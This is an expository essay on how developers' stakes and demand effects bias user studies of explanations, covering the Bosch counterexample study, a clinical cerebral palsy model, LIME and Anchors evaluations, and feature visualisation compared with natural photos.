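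The ratio of 5 is probably a poor guide to explanation studies. Their participants are often students or professionals, who are usually closer in status to the researcher than a rickshaw driver is to a foreign scientist. The ratios for students, 1.7 and 2.3, are more relevant, but they are still large enough to make one of two equally good explanations look clearly better.

However, most of the students recognised the better clip even when the interviewer claimed the worse one. A blurred video is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether a list of three features accurately describes how a model reached its score. A loan officer who cannot tell has little to judge by except the developer's enthusiasm. An explanation study that asks for opinions may therefore be closer to the experiment with identical clips, even when one explanation is better.

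### Remedies and their limits

Neutral wording is the easiest remedy, and the Bangalore interviews with the neutral script are direct evidence for it. The bank's analytics team could likewise call the screens "version A" and "version B" when speaking to officers, and assign the letters at random.

Relabelling the screens would not prevent bias, because the officers would still recognise the one they already know. This bias may even favour the old version, since people often judge an updated interface against the first one they learned. HSE University's *Overcoming Baby Duck Syndrome* reports an experiment in which using the updated interface again reduced this bias, so a practice period might help.

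Researchers can also hide who made which version, for example by using an outside recruiter and leaving the developers' names off the materials. This works best when the two explanation methods look alike. When only one screen has an explanation, a between-subjects design conceals the comparison better. The developers' colleagues may still recognise the project.

An interviewer who does not know which version the team built cannot favour it through tone of voice or follow-up questions, just as a questioner who did not know the answer could not signal it to Clever Hans. Readers of a published study can rarely check whether the interviewer knew. In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012) examined methods sections in two psychology journals and found that they usually gave little or no information about what might have shaped the experimenters' expectations.

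Participants may want to please even a blinded interviewer. Dell and colleagues recommend reducing the social distance between interviewer and participant, but this only partly solves the problem, since the local interviewer's claim also swayed many drivers. An outsider may be unable to answer a specialist's questions about the tool, and blinding the interviewer does not change the developers' choice of task and baseline.

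At the end of a study, researchers can ask participants what they thought the hypothesis was. An open question is better than multiple choice, which may give the answer away. If nobody guessed correctly, the result is unlikely to come from participants deliberately trying to help. If many did, the result needs more caution, but it is not necessarily wrong. Woodley and colleagues' participants, for example, learned the hypothesis and behaved no differently.

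Comparing participants who guessed with those who did not is unreliable, because those who guessed may also be more attentive and better at the task. Excluding them after seeing the results would give the team another way to tilt the analysis. The question would also miss participants who were not trying to help but sincerely came to see the developer's version as better, as many in Bangalore seem to have done.

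Researchers who still suspect bias can try to measure it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) gave participants cues about the researchers' aims to see how far their answers would move. The World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* explains that one group heard a hypothesis and another group heard its opposite. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting limits on the bias averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A later review of experimental economics, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that good design is usually enough and that this technique works well when concerns remain.

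The bank could tell half of its officers that the team expects the three features to help, and the other half that the team expects them to get in the way. If the features improved decisions by a similar amount in both groups, wanting to please the team would be a poor explanation for the gain. But the test is convincing only if this hint is stronger than the cues already present, and one sentence in the instructions may not outweigh having the developer in the room. The test also needs enough people to divide into groups, so it wouldn't work for the evaluations Suh and colleagues found with two or three domain experts.

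## Explanations tested inside the organisation that made them

The Bangalore interviewers could recruit strangers because anybody can judge a video, but far fewer people can judge an explanation written for specialists. Many of those people work for the organisation that developed it. Two research teams in this position, at the engineering company Bosch and at a Norwegian hospital, studied explanations with insiders as participants and described the risks of doing so in their papers.

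### What the Bosch engineers saw

The Bosch study, *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023), is about checking car designs, not about AI. It used a model checker, a program that takes a description of a system and checks whether the system can ever break a given rule. If it can, the program produces a counterexample, a list of states leading step by step from the start to the violation, with the values of the system's variables. The engineer has to work out from this list what is wrong with the design.

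One design in the study was an airbag system that should fire when any of four sensors detects a collision. One part of the system processes the sensor signals and another triggers the airbag. Each part has its own specification, and together these should guarantee that the whole system meets its own. If they do not, the model checker prints a long logical formula followed by a counterexample.

The team's explanation lists the conflicting specifications in nearly plain English, along with the components they belong to. It also marks the state where the error occurs and gives the expected value. For a power steering system, for example, it showed that a variable was "Passive" in the third state but should have been "Master".

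Testing this on colleagues carries the same risks as testing an explanation of an AI model on them. However, the Bosch team had the advantage that a design fault has a right answer, so they could mark the engineers' work as well as ask for their opinions.

### Thirteen engineers, before and after

The team first surveyed 41 Bosch engineers about formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes model checking. It recruited them through internal mailing lists and then by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. Because this can bring in several people from the same project, the team accepted at most four from each project. It then invited survey participants who knew formal methods to an experiment, and 13 took part.

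The experiment had a one-group before-and-after design, with no control group. The engineers worked remotely and anonymously. They first watched an introductory video and looked for the fault in the airbag using the raw output. They then watched a video presenting the team's explanation approach and used the explanation to look for a fault in the power steering, a real Bosch product.

| Engineers (of 13) who | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
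|---|---|---|
| felt that they understood the output | 6 | 12 |
| agreed that it could save or saves time | 6 | 13 |
| agreed that it made them confident ("more confident" in the second test) | 6 | 13 |
| identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| gave the correct reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

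The number of correct fixes is probably the most informative result, because engineers could copy the inconsistent specifications and components from the explanation but had to work out the fixes themselves.

Even so, 13 people is a very small sample. The rise from 4 to 9 is strongest as evidence if five engineers improved and none got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

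### How scores could rise without a real benefit

Practice is the simplest other reason the engineers might have improved. One participant had not worked with formal specifications for five years. Someone like that may spend much of the first test remembering how to read them and working out what the questions mean, then do better in the second test whatever is on the screen. If practice alone raised the chance of identifying all the inconsistent specifications from 30% to 70%, and the explanation had no effect, about 4 of 13 engineers would succeed in the first test and 9 in the second, matching the table.

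That would be a large practice effect, especially since the team deliberately made the second system harder. Eleven of the 13 engineers rated the airbag on the "not difficult" side of the scale, while 7 rated the power steering as difficult. But the study design can't rule out a practice effect, because the output, the system and the engineers' experience all changed at once.

The engineers also had time to learn between the tests. In *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) planned to hold both tests on the same day to limit outside influences. In the 2023 article, the team reports that the second test took place up to fifteen days after the first, but also that it did not modify the design. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the team preregistered its plan.

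Loyalty could raise the scores too. The team told participants that the results would inform the use of its approach in real Bosch projects. The team meant this to encourage realistic answers, since the engineers might have to work with the tool. But the announcement also gave loyal engineers a reason to rate generously and try harder in the second test, because low ratings could harm a colleague's project.

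An engineer with no such loyalty could still tell which output the researchers hoped would do better, because a video about their approach came between the tests. The Bangalore experiment measured how far this kind of knowledge can shift opinions. The wording of the questions at Bosch added to the problem. In the first test, engineers judged whether the raw output allowed them to understand inconsistencies, and in the second, whether the explanation allowed them to "better understand" them. Someone who had understood the raw output could agree with the second statement because the explanation was slightly clearer. The rise in agreement from 9 engineers to all 13 therefore compares responses to different statements.

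Selection alone cannot make scores rise between two tests taken by the same people, but it can make the other effects larger. The 13 participants had answered a survey on formal methods and then volunteered for a longer experiment, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most engineers and more willing to help. Up to four could also have come from the same project, where they may have discussed the tool or shared its problems.

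Kaleeswaran and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that participants may answer too positively because the intervention overwhelms them, "including the fact that we have developed the counterexample explanation approach". The 2021 protocol also warned of overly positive answers but did not mention who built the tool. The team used anonymity as one remedy, but a question about using the approach in the engineer's own project also asked for the project's name and a contact person. The team added the marked tasks partly to guard against empty praise, but it accepted a response as valid if the engineer had merely attempted some of them.

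The engineers were least favourable when asked about their own projects. Only 4 of the 13 were positive, 5 were negative and 4 had no opinion, although 10 had said that the approach was usable in real-world development. They mostly blamed existing tools and processes that did not fit the approach. That is plausible, but they may also have found it easier to praise a colleague's tool in general than to volunteer their own projects for it.

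Two of the team's choices favoured the raw output over its own explanation. It chose a harder system for the second test, and it highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which the model checker does not do. The study shows that engineers could use the explanation on a real product and liked it. But the article's conclusion that the results "prove" the approach helps is too strong, because nobody knows how the same engineers would have done on a second test with the raw output.

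### Two researchers who were also informants

The hospital study involved AI, but it was a case study rather than an experiment. Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke (2025), in *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need*, followed a development team for 18 months while it was building an application around a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The researchers interviewed the developers, sat in on their meetings and observed three clinicians using successive versions with nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

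The developers asked the clinicians in advance what explanations they needed, but the clinicians struggled to answer, so the team began with only a risk score. The first infant's score was 1%, and a physiotherapist who was slightly worried about the child asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. Clinicians used it to find the high-risk stretches, watch them again and compare the prediction with their own judgment.

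For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and did another assessment, on which the infant performed poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. The developers had expected to need feature attributions but concluded that the graph was enough to earn the clinicians' trust.

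The observations are good evidence of how these clinicians used the graph. They do not show that it improved diagnosis, because even skilled clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy confidently before seven months, and these examinations took place at about three months. The researchers warn of an "illusion of understanding", where clinicians assume that the model reasons as they do. The graph shows when the predicted risk is high, but not whether a clenched fist caused it.

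In the study by Sporsem and colleagues, two co-authors, Inga Strümke and Lars Adde, were also informants. The team names three resulting risks: people's expectations could influence what happened, informants could give socially desirable answers, and the analysis could favour what the researchers already believed. To reduce these risks, only Sporsem and Finserås collected and analysed the data, and Strümke and Adde joined at the writing stage. The team also supported its claims with direct quotations and observations, and it accepts that some bias may remain.

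Keeping the informants away from the data was sensible, but it did not make the analysts independent. The acknowledgements of an earlier version name Adde as one of two PhD supervisors, which suggests that at least one analyst had reason to care about his opinion. The final version discloses that Adde may also benefit financially if the system is sold. The clinicians may not have seen the observer as neutral, since he wore medical scrubs and showed a physiotherapist the first prediction on his own laptop.

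The finding that clinicians did not need technical explanations is more credible because Strümke and Adde, who had both co-written research on such explanations for this model, had little to gain from it. The claim that clinicians came to trust the system deserves more caution, because it benefits anyone who hopes to sell the system.

### What insiders can offer

Neither team could easily have replaced its participants with outsiders. The Bosch team thought finding 30 to 40 people who knew model checking was too ambitious even inside the company, and each participant had to give up working time. Outsiders would also have struggled to get the specifications of a commercial steering system. At the hospital, interviews away from the clinic had yielded little, and the most useful request came from a physiotherapist who had just examined an infant.

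Insiders can also find problems that would not show up in a generic task, such as the mismatch between the explanation approach and Bosch's existing tools. Developers also know how to set up their own system properly, which is one possible explanation for their success in the clinical software trials that doesn't involve bias.

*User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* describes crowd-sourced studies in which outside participants used minimal counterexamples, which leave out whatever is not needed to show the fault. These helped participants in some cases and hindered them in others. The result is more mixed than Bosch's, but the studies tested a different aid on people who were not working on car safety.

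### A fairer test with the same engineers

The Bosch team argued that a true experiment with fewer participants would threaten external validity. But random assignment is possible with the same 13 engineers. Each could still complete two tasks, one with the raw output and one with the explanation added. The team would prepare two real systems of similar difficulty and randomly decide, for each engineer, which system comes first and which has the explanation.

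Practice would then help both formats. If engineers succeeded 30% of the time on their first task and 70% on their second, and the explanation had no effect, each format would average 50% with groups of equal size. The false gain from 4 to 9 would disappear. But engineers who start with the explanation may learn from it how to read raw output, which would hide part of a real benefit. A practice round with both formats would reduce this problem.

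The result would still be imprecise with thirteen engineers. With one fault per format, at least six engineers would have to do better with the explanation, and none worse, for the result to pass the 5% significance threshold. Using several shorter faults per format would make each engineer's score more precise, but it would take more working time.

An outside facilitator should send the invitations, run the sessions and hold the data. The facilitator would call the formats A and B, promise engineers that the developers will never see individual answers, and draw names at random from a list of qualified staff instead of asking participants to suggest friends. The two university researchers on the Bosch study would not count as outsiders, because they had also helped to develop the approach. The developers would still choose realistic systems and check the technical details, but they would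 do so before the random assignment.

The people who mark the reasons and fixes should not know which format the engineer used. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on programming methods that took this precaution. One researcher extracted the measurements from the participants' programs without knowing the hypotheses or who had used which method. The analysts then received data with the groups labelled A and B, and learned what the labels meant only after finishing the analysis.

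At Bosch, two engineers from outside the project could mark the answers against a key written in advance. Some answers would reveal the explanation's format by repeating its phrases, so the facilitator should first rewrite them in a standard form. The engineers would probably still recognise the new format, so the study should report correct fixes as its main result and opinions separately.

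## LIME and Anchors in their authors' studies and in later tests

LIME and Anchors explain almost any model and their code is public, so other teams have tested both. Few outsiders could have tested the Bosch explanation, which needed specialists and confidential designs. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin created LIME and Anchors and ran the first user studies of them, with favourable results. Later teams found clear benefits only for some data and tasks, but their tasks also differed from those in the first studies.

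### How LIME works

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces a feature attribution for a single output, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a review, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original.

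Suppose a model gives a film review a 70% chance of being positive (the numbers here are invented), and the only words that matter are "great" and "slow". Testing the review with or without each word gives four versions to try.

| "great" | "slow" | Model's output | Weight | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.70 | 1 | 0.69 |
| kept | deleted | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| deleted | kept | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
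| deleted | deleted | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.43, adds 0.48 if "great" is present and subtracts 0.22 if "slow" is present. The user sees "great +0.48, slow −0.22". The fit is within about 0.01 for the first three versions but off by 0.07 for the last, which has little weight because it is least like the original. The explanation is called local because versions closer to the original count more in the fit.

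In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model being explained, x is the original input, z is an altered copy, z′ records which words remain in z, and πₓ(z) is the weight of z. L is the weighted squared error in the last column of the table, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words, select them with lasso, a standard technique, and then fit a score for each. For images, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

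### How an Anchor works

Users cannot tell from a LIME score which other inputs it applies to. In "this movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes the model towards "positive", but a user who applied that score to "not good" would be wrong. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed if-then rules instead. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive, whatever the other words are.

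A rule A is an anchor for input x if x satisfies it and

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered copy of x and τ is 0.95 in the paper. The program starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and samples altered copies to estimate how often the prediction stays the same. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most cases. For a model of loan defaults, one anchor was simply a credit score of 649 or less, which nearly guaranteed the prediction "bad loan".

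When a case is close to the model's decision boundary, the Anchors rule can become too specific to be useful. For a man with a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule had nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats Anchors as a borderline attribution method because its rules don't give each feature a score.

### A bad classifier built to be caught

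In their best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It labeled an animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The paper does not say how the team recruited them. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model labelled one husky on snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction, and answered again.

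The number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background, as judged by three independent evaluators, rose from 12 to 25. Chance alone would rarely produce a net gain of 13 students. If no student changed in the other direction, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times.

But the study had no control group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. Nearly half of the students had already noticed the snow, and being asked the same question again suggests that there is more to find. The study also had no classifier without a fault, so trust would have fallen in the same way if seeing explanations made students suspicious of any model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) avoids this problem in a test of other attribution methods, in which people rated dog-breed classifiers with several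 faults and one with none.

The fault was also one that LIME could display, because snow fills whole patches of a photo and LIME for images highlights patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a fault that LIME could not show in this way, in which a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", since the tone is in every patch. Had they planted that fault, the students would probably have learned little from the explanations. The experiment shows that LIME can help trained people confirm a fault of a kind it can display. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but conclude more broadly that the experiment demonstrates the value of explanations for knowing when not to trust a classifier.

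### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The other two LIME studies used a fault that the team had not planted. In a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, a classifier can separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism using irrelevant header words. "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. A classifier trained on the posts scored 94.0% on similar posts but 57.3% on new web pages about religion. After the team removed many of the misleading features by hand, a second classifier scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

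Workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations for both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each of the four conditions had 100 people. The explanations came from LIME or from a cruder method that removes the most influential words one by one. The example posts were chosen at random or by an algorithm that looks for varied, representative ones. People chose well in all four conditions, and did best with LIME and the algorithm's examples.

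No group saw the posts without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that test accuracy would have led to the wrong choice, but they did not ask anyone to choose using the accuracy figures. They also cite earlier research in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem, which makes it plausible that explanations helped. Still, the two classifiers differed mainly in their use of words obviously unrelated to religion, which may be why even the cruder explanations worked.

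In the final study, workers deleted words that they thought the worse classifier should ignore. Ten people each produced a classifier in the first round. In each of two further rounds, five people edited every classifier from the round before, which resulted in 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the religion web pages rose, although each person spent only 3.6 minutes on a round. The workers did not know that these pages existed, so wanting to please the researchers could hardly have raised the score. But the study compared only two ways of choosing examples, both with LIME, and a plain list of common words might also have prompted people to delete "Posting".

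### Anchors against LIME

The 2018 study tested whether 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course could predict models' outputs. They predicted two models' outputs from tables of data, one about income and one about reoffending, and a third model's answers to questions about two images. Each student saw LIME explanations for one table and one image, and Anchors explanations for the other table and image. They made predictions first without explanations, then after seeing one explanation, and for the tables again after seeing two.

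Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The main measure was precision, the share of the students' predictions that were correct. In the table below, "right overall" is the product of the other two figures, which is roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

| Task (explanations seen) | LIME: answered | Right if answered | Right overall | Anchors: answered | Right if answered | Right overall |
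|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1) | 89% | 68% | 61% | 43% | 100% | 43% |
| Income (2) | 78% | 90% | 71% | 62% | 87% | 54% |
| Reoffending (1) | 55% | 98% | 54% | 25% | 98% | 24% |
| Reoffending (2) | 63% | 73% | 46% | 45% | 96% | 43% |
| First image (1) | 72% | 58% | 41% | 32% | 93% | 30% |
| Second image (1) | 54% | 76% | 41% | 27% | 99% | 27% |

The paper concludes that Anchors gave higher precision with less effort. Students answered faster with Anchors in all six comparisons, and their precision was much higher in four. But they answered less often. When unanswered cases are included, students made more correct predictions with LIME in every comparison, though only narrowly for reoffending after two explanations. If a coin toss had replaced every "I don't know" on the two tabular datasets, students would have made more correct predictions with LIME in two of the four comparisons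 and with Anchors in the other two.

Which score matters depends on the use. Knowing when not to answer is valuable where a confident mistake would do serious harm, and students with Anchors were better at this. But Anchors is designed specifically to provide high precision on a limited set of cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already named coverage, precision and effort as the properties to look for in *Nothing Else Matters*, so they chose these measures before seeing the students' results, but while they were developing the method.

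The figures are also noisy. If the students were split evenly, the 98% precision for Anchors on the reoffending task came from about 32 answers by 13 people. Precision with LIME on the same task fell from 98% to 73% after a second explanation, a drop that may be mostly chance.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred Anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The researchers had created both methods, so they had no obvious reason to want LIME to fail, but they were introducing Anchors in this paper and needed them to improve on LIME.

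### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

A prediction test is meaningless if the explanation contains the answer, as the bank's feature scores do. LIME's display even includes the model's predicted probability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests to prevent this leakage.

In their forward simulation test, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predict its output for new cases. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the new cases again, without seeing explanations for those cases. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input and the model's output, and predict the output for an altered version of that input. They then repeat the task with an explanation of the original output.

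Participants had to answer every question, so a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases. Because the model was right on half of the cases, someone who ignored it and judged for themselves whether a film review was positive would match its output only half the time.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They did the tests in person and gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and tabular income data. The study covered five methods, three of which were partly or wholly the team's own. Hase and Bansal adapted two from image research: Prototype, which compares the input with a similar known case, and Decision Boundary, which lists small edits that would flip the output. The third, Composite, combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the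 explanations.

| Method | Team's own? | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | no | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | yes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | yes | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | yes | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were significant: LIME on tabular data (P = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (P = 0.032). The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same responses in different ways, so the 20 comparisons are not independent. One false positive at the 5% level would be unsurprising among 20 comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for even ten. LIME's gain has a margin of error of about 9 points.

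The researchers write that any improvement must come from the explanations, but they overlook the effect of practice. Participants had also seen the examples and questions a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Practice probably doesn't explain all of LIME's gain, because the Composite group had the same practice and barely improved. But the Composite explanation included LIME's, so either the extra material hindered participants or LIME's result was partly due to chance.

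Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both kinds of data, even though it raised accuracy by only one point on text. When a rating was 5 instead of 4, the estimated change in the chance of a correct answer was between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. Hase and Bansal rightly say that this does not prove ratings and accuracy are unrelated. But ratings alone would have given a team little idea which explanations helped people predict.

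Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, also found little benefit from LIME on text. Crowd workers predicted whether a model would label a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident. They saw explanations during training but not in the test questions. LIME and another popular attribution method did not definitively improve predictions, and for BERT, a neural language model, people who had seen these explanations edited reviews no more effectively than people who had seen none. A list of influential words from a simple linear model that the team had trained to imitate BERT did help with editing.

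In the fake-review task, people could not rely on common sense as they could with snow or "Posting". Humans identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, and the model used obscure cues such as the words "my" and "family".

### Data scientists and charts they could not read

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested professionals on faults that resembled those in their daily work. They used two tools, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM), but did not test LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the features. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the model directly.

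The team interviewed six data scientists about common problems and built these into a data set. For example, it changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. It then watched 11 people from a large technology company explore the data with one of the tools. They noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Only four raised doubts about the spike at age 38, and one who saw it said the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

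The team also surveyed 197 data scientists. For the chart explaining a single prediction, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Some participants saw charts with feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but not their confidence that the explanations were reasonable or their willingness to deploy the model.

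Three of the authors, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, had also co-written *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the software that produced the GAM charts. Participants using the GAM charts read them more accurately than those using SHAP read theirs, and found the task less demanding. This comparison favours the authors' own tool and deserves some caution, especially since the two tools explained different models. The finding that people misread both kinds of chart is more credible, because the authors had nothing to gain from it.

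The study of data scientists also makes the husky result look less general. Both studies involved people trained in machine learning, but the students examined one striking fault after being asked directly how the model worked, while the data scientists had to find several less obvious faults.

### What the change of team can explain

LIME and Anchors did worse in later tests than in their creators' studies, but the later teams also changed the task. Spotting that a model relies on snow is easier than predicting its output for a new case, so LIME could help with the first and not the second, whoever ran the study. Hase and Bansal also removed the "I don't know" option, which alone could have eliminated much of Anchors' advantage.

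Some of the later teams also had a stake in the results. Hase and Bansal included three of their own methods in the comparison, although they reported disappointing results for most of them. Ribeiro co-wrote *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether it was right or wrong. Researchers who create explanation methods can therefore still publish unfavourable results about explanations.

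Outsiders would have to repeat one of the original studies with the same task, measure and kind of participants to isolate the effect of who runs it. A repeat of the husky test could add a reliable classifier and a group that sees the photos twice without explanations, but it should keep the original condition for comparison.

### LIME in tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has not settled whether LIME's scores help people understand a model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 online participants a loan model's recommendations with one of six types of chart. Comprehension was highest with LIME's chart (41.2 points) and lowest with Anchors' (23.0). But to isolate the effect of visual design, the team standardised the charts' content, using SHAP's values and order of importance by default, so the study tested LIME's layout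 and not its algorithm.

The questions also favoured bar charts like LIME's. Participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards the decision. LIME's chart shows all of this, while an Anchor doesn't score individual features. The 2018 study had instead measured what Anchors are good at. Both results are weak evidence of whether a loan officer would make better decisions, which is a different skill from reading a chart or predicting a model's output.

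*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by AI made charts clearer to 128 online participants. One of its seven scenarios used a LIME chart about heart attack risk. The study measured only perceived understanding and trust, which Hase and Bansal's results suggest are poor guides to actual understanding. Among studies with clinicians, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists one positive and one neutral result for LIME. In the positive study, which was about sepsis, physicians ranked the important features before seeing LIME's, a sensible precaution against simply agreeing with the explanation.

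LIME has also become a standard baseline for newer methods. *Proto-lm* (2023), for example, introduces a language model with built-in explanations and compares it with LIME by asking people to reproduce the model's outputs. In one of the paper's conditions, people saw the explanation together with the model's decision, which they could copy. In such comparisons, the newer method's developers choose the task, an advantage LIME's creators had in their own studies.

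Much recent work on prediction tests has moved on to explanations that language models write about their own behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reuses the before-and-after design with both people and AI judges. Replacing participants with AI is cheaper but brings back the leakage problem in another form. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a language model can bypass the explanation when predicting another model's output, so an AI judge may score highly even if the explanation would not help a person.

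Professional analysts have used LIME in fraud review. Outside that setting, the best evidence for LIME is still Hase and Bansal's result on tabular data, which came from a few students per method. On text, neither their study nor Arora and colleagues' found that LIME clearly helped people predict the model's outputs.

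## Explanations of image classifiers tested against simple alternatives

LIME's and Anchors' developers chose what to compare their methods with. Outside teams later tested explanations of image classifiers against simple alternatives that the developers had not tried. Nine ordinary photos helped people more than one widely used technique did.

### Images made to excite one unit

An image classifier is usually a neural network with thousands of units, each of which responds to some pattern in a picture. A unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds. Feature visualisation tries to explain what a unit responds to by synthesising an image that makes its activation as high as possible.

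In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly to increase that activation, and repeats this 2,560 times. Alone, this produces noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but mean nothing to people. The program therefore also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain, and uses an adjusted calculation to reduce fine-grained noise.

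Synthesizing an image is harder than searching a collection of photos for the ones that excite the unit most, but Olah and colleagues argue that it is more informative because it separates what makes a unit respond from whatever usually appears alongside it. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photos may not show which of the two excites a unit, whereas a synthetic image could contain only eyes.

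The article reports no user study. Its evidence is the images, including an appendix covering the whole network, so readers can look beyond the selected examples. The team also acknowledges the advantages of photos. The synthetic image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, while a more varied set of synthetic images suggested fur texture. The team checked the fur interpretation against photos that activated the unit, one of which showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

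### Nine ordinary photos

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw two photos, one that strongly excited a unit and one that did the opposite, and had to pick the one that excited it. In two of the three conditions, they also saw nine reference images that the unit responded to most and nine that it responded to least. These were synthetic images in one condition and ordinary photos in the other. The third condition had no reference images. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

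Ten people familiar with this type of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photos, and close to chance with no references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photos. In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photos when they saw the same display. With only one reference image, their accuracy fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and photos helped more than synthetic images even for units that looked especially easy to interpret.

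The team had included the photos as a simple baseline and was surprised that they did better than feature visualisation. It had not invented feature visualisation, but two of its senior members, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, had created BagNet, a rival approach to making image classifiers understandable. This gave the team a much weaker stake in the result than if it had been testing its own method.

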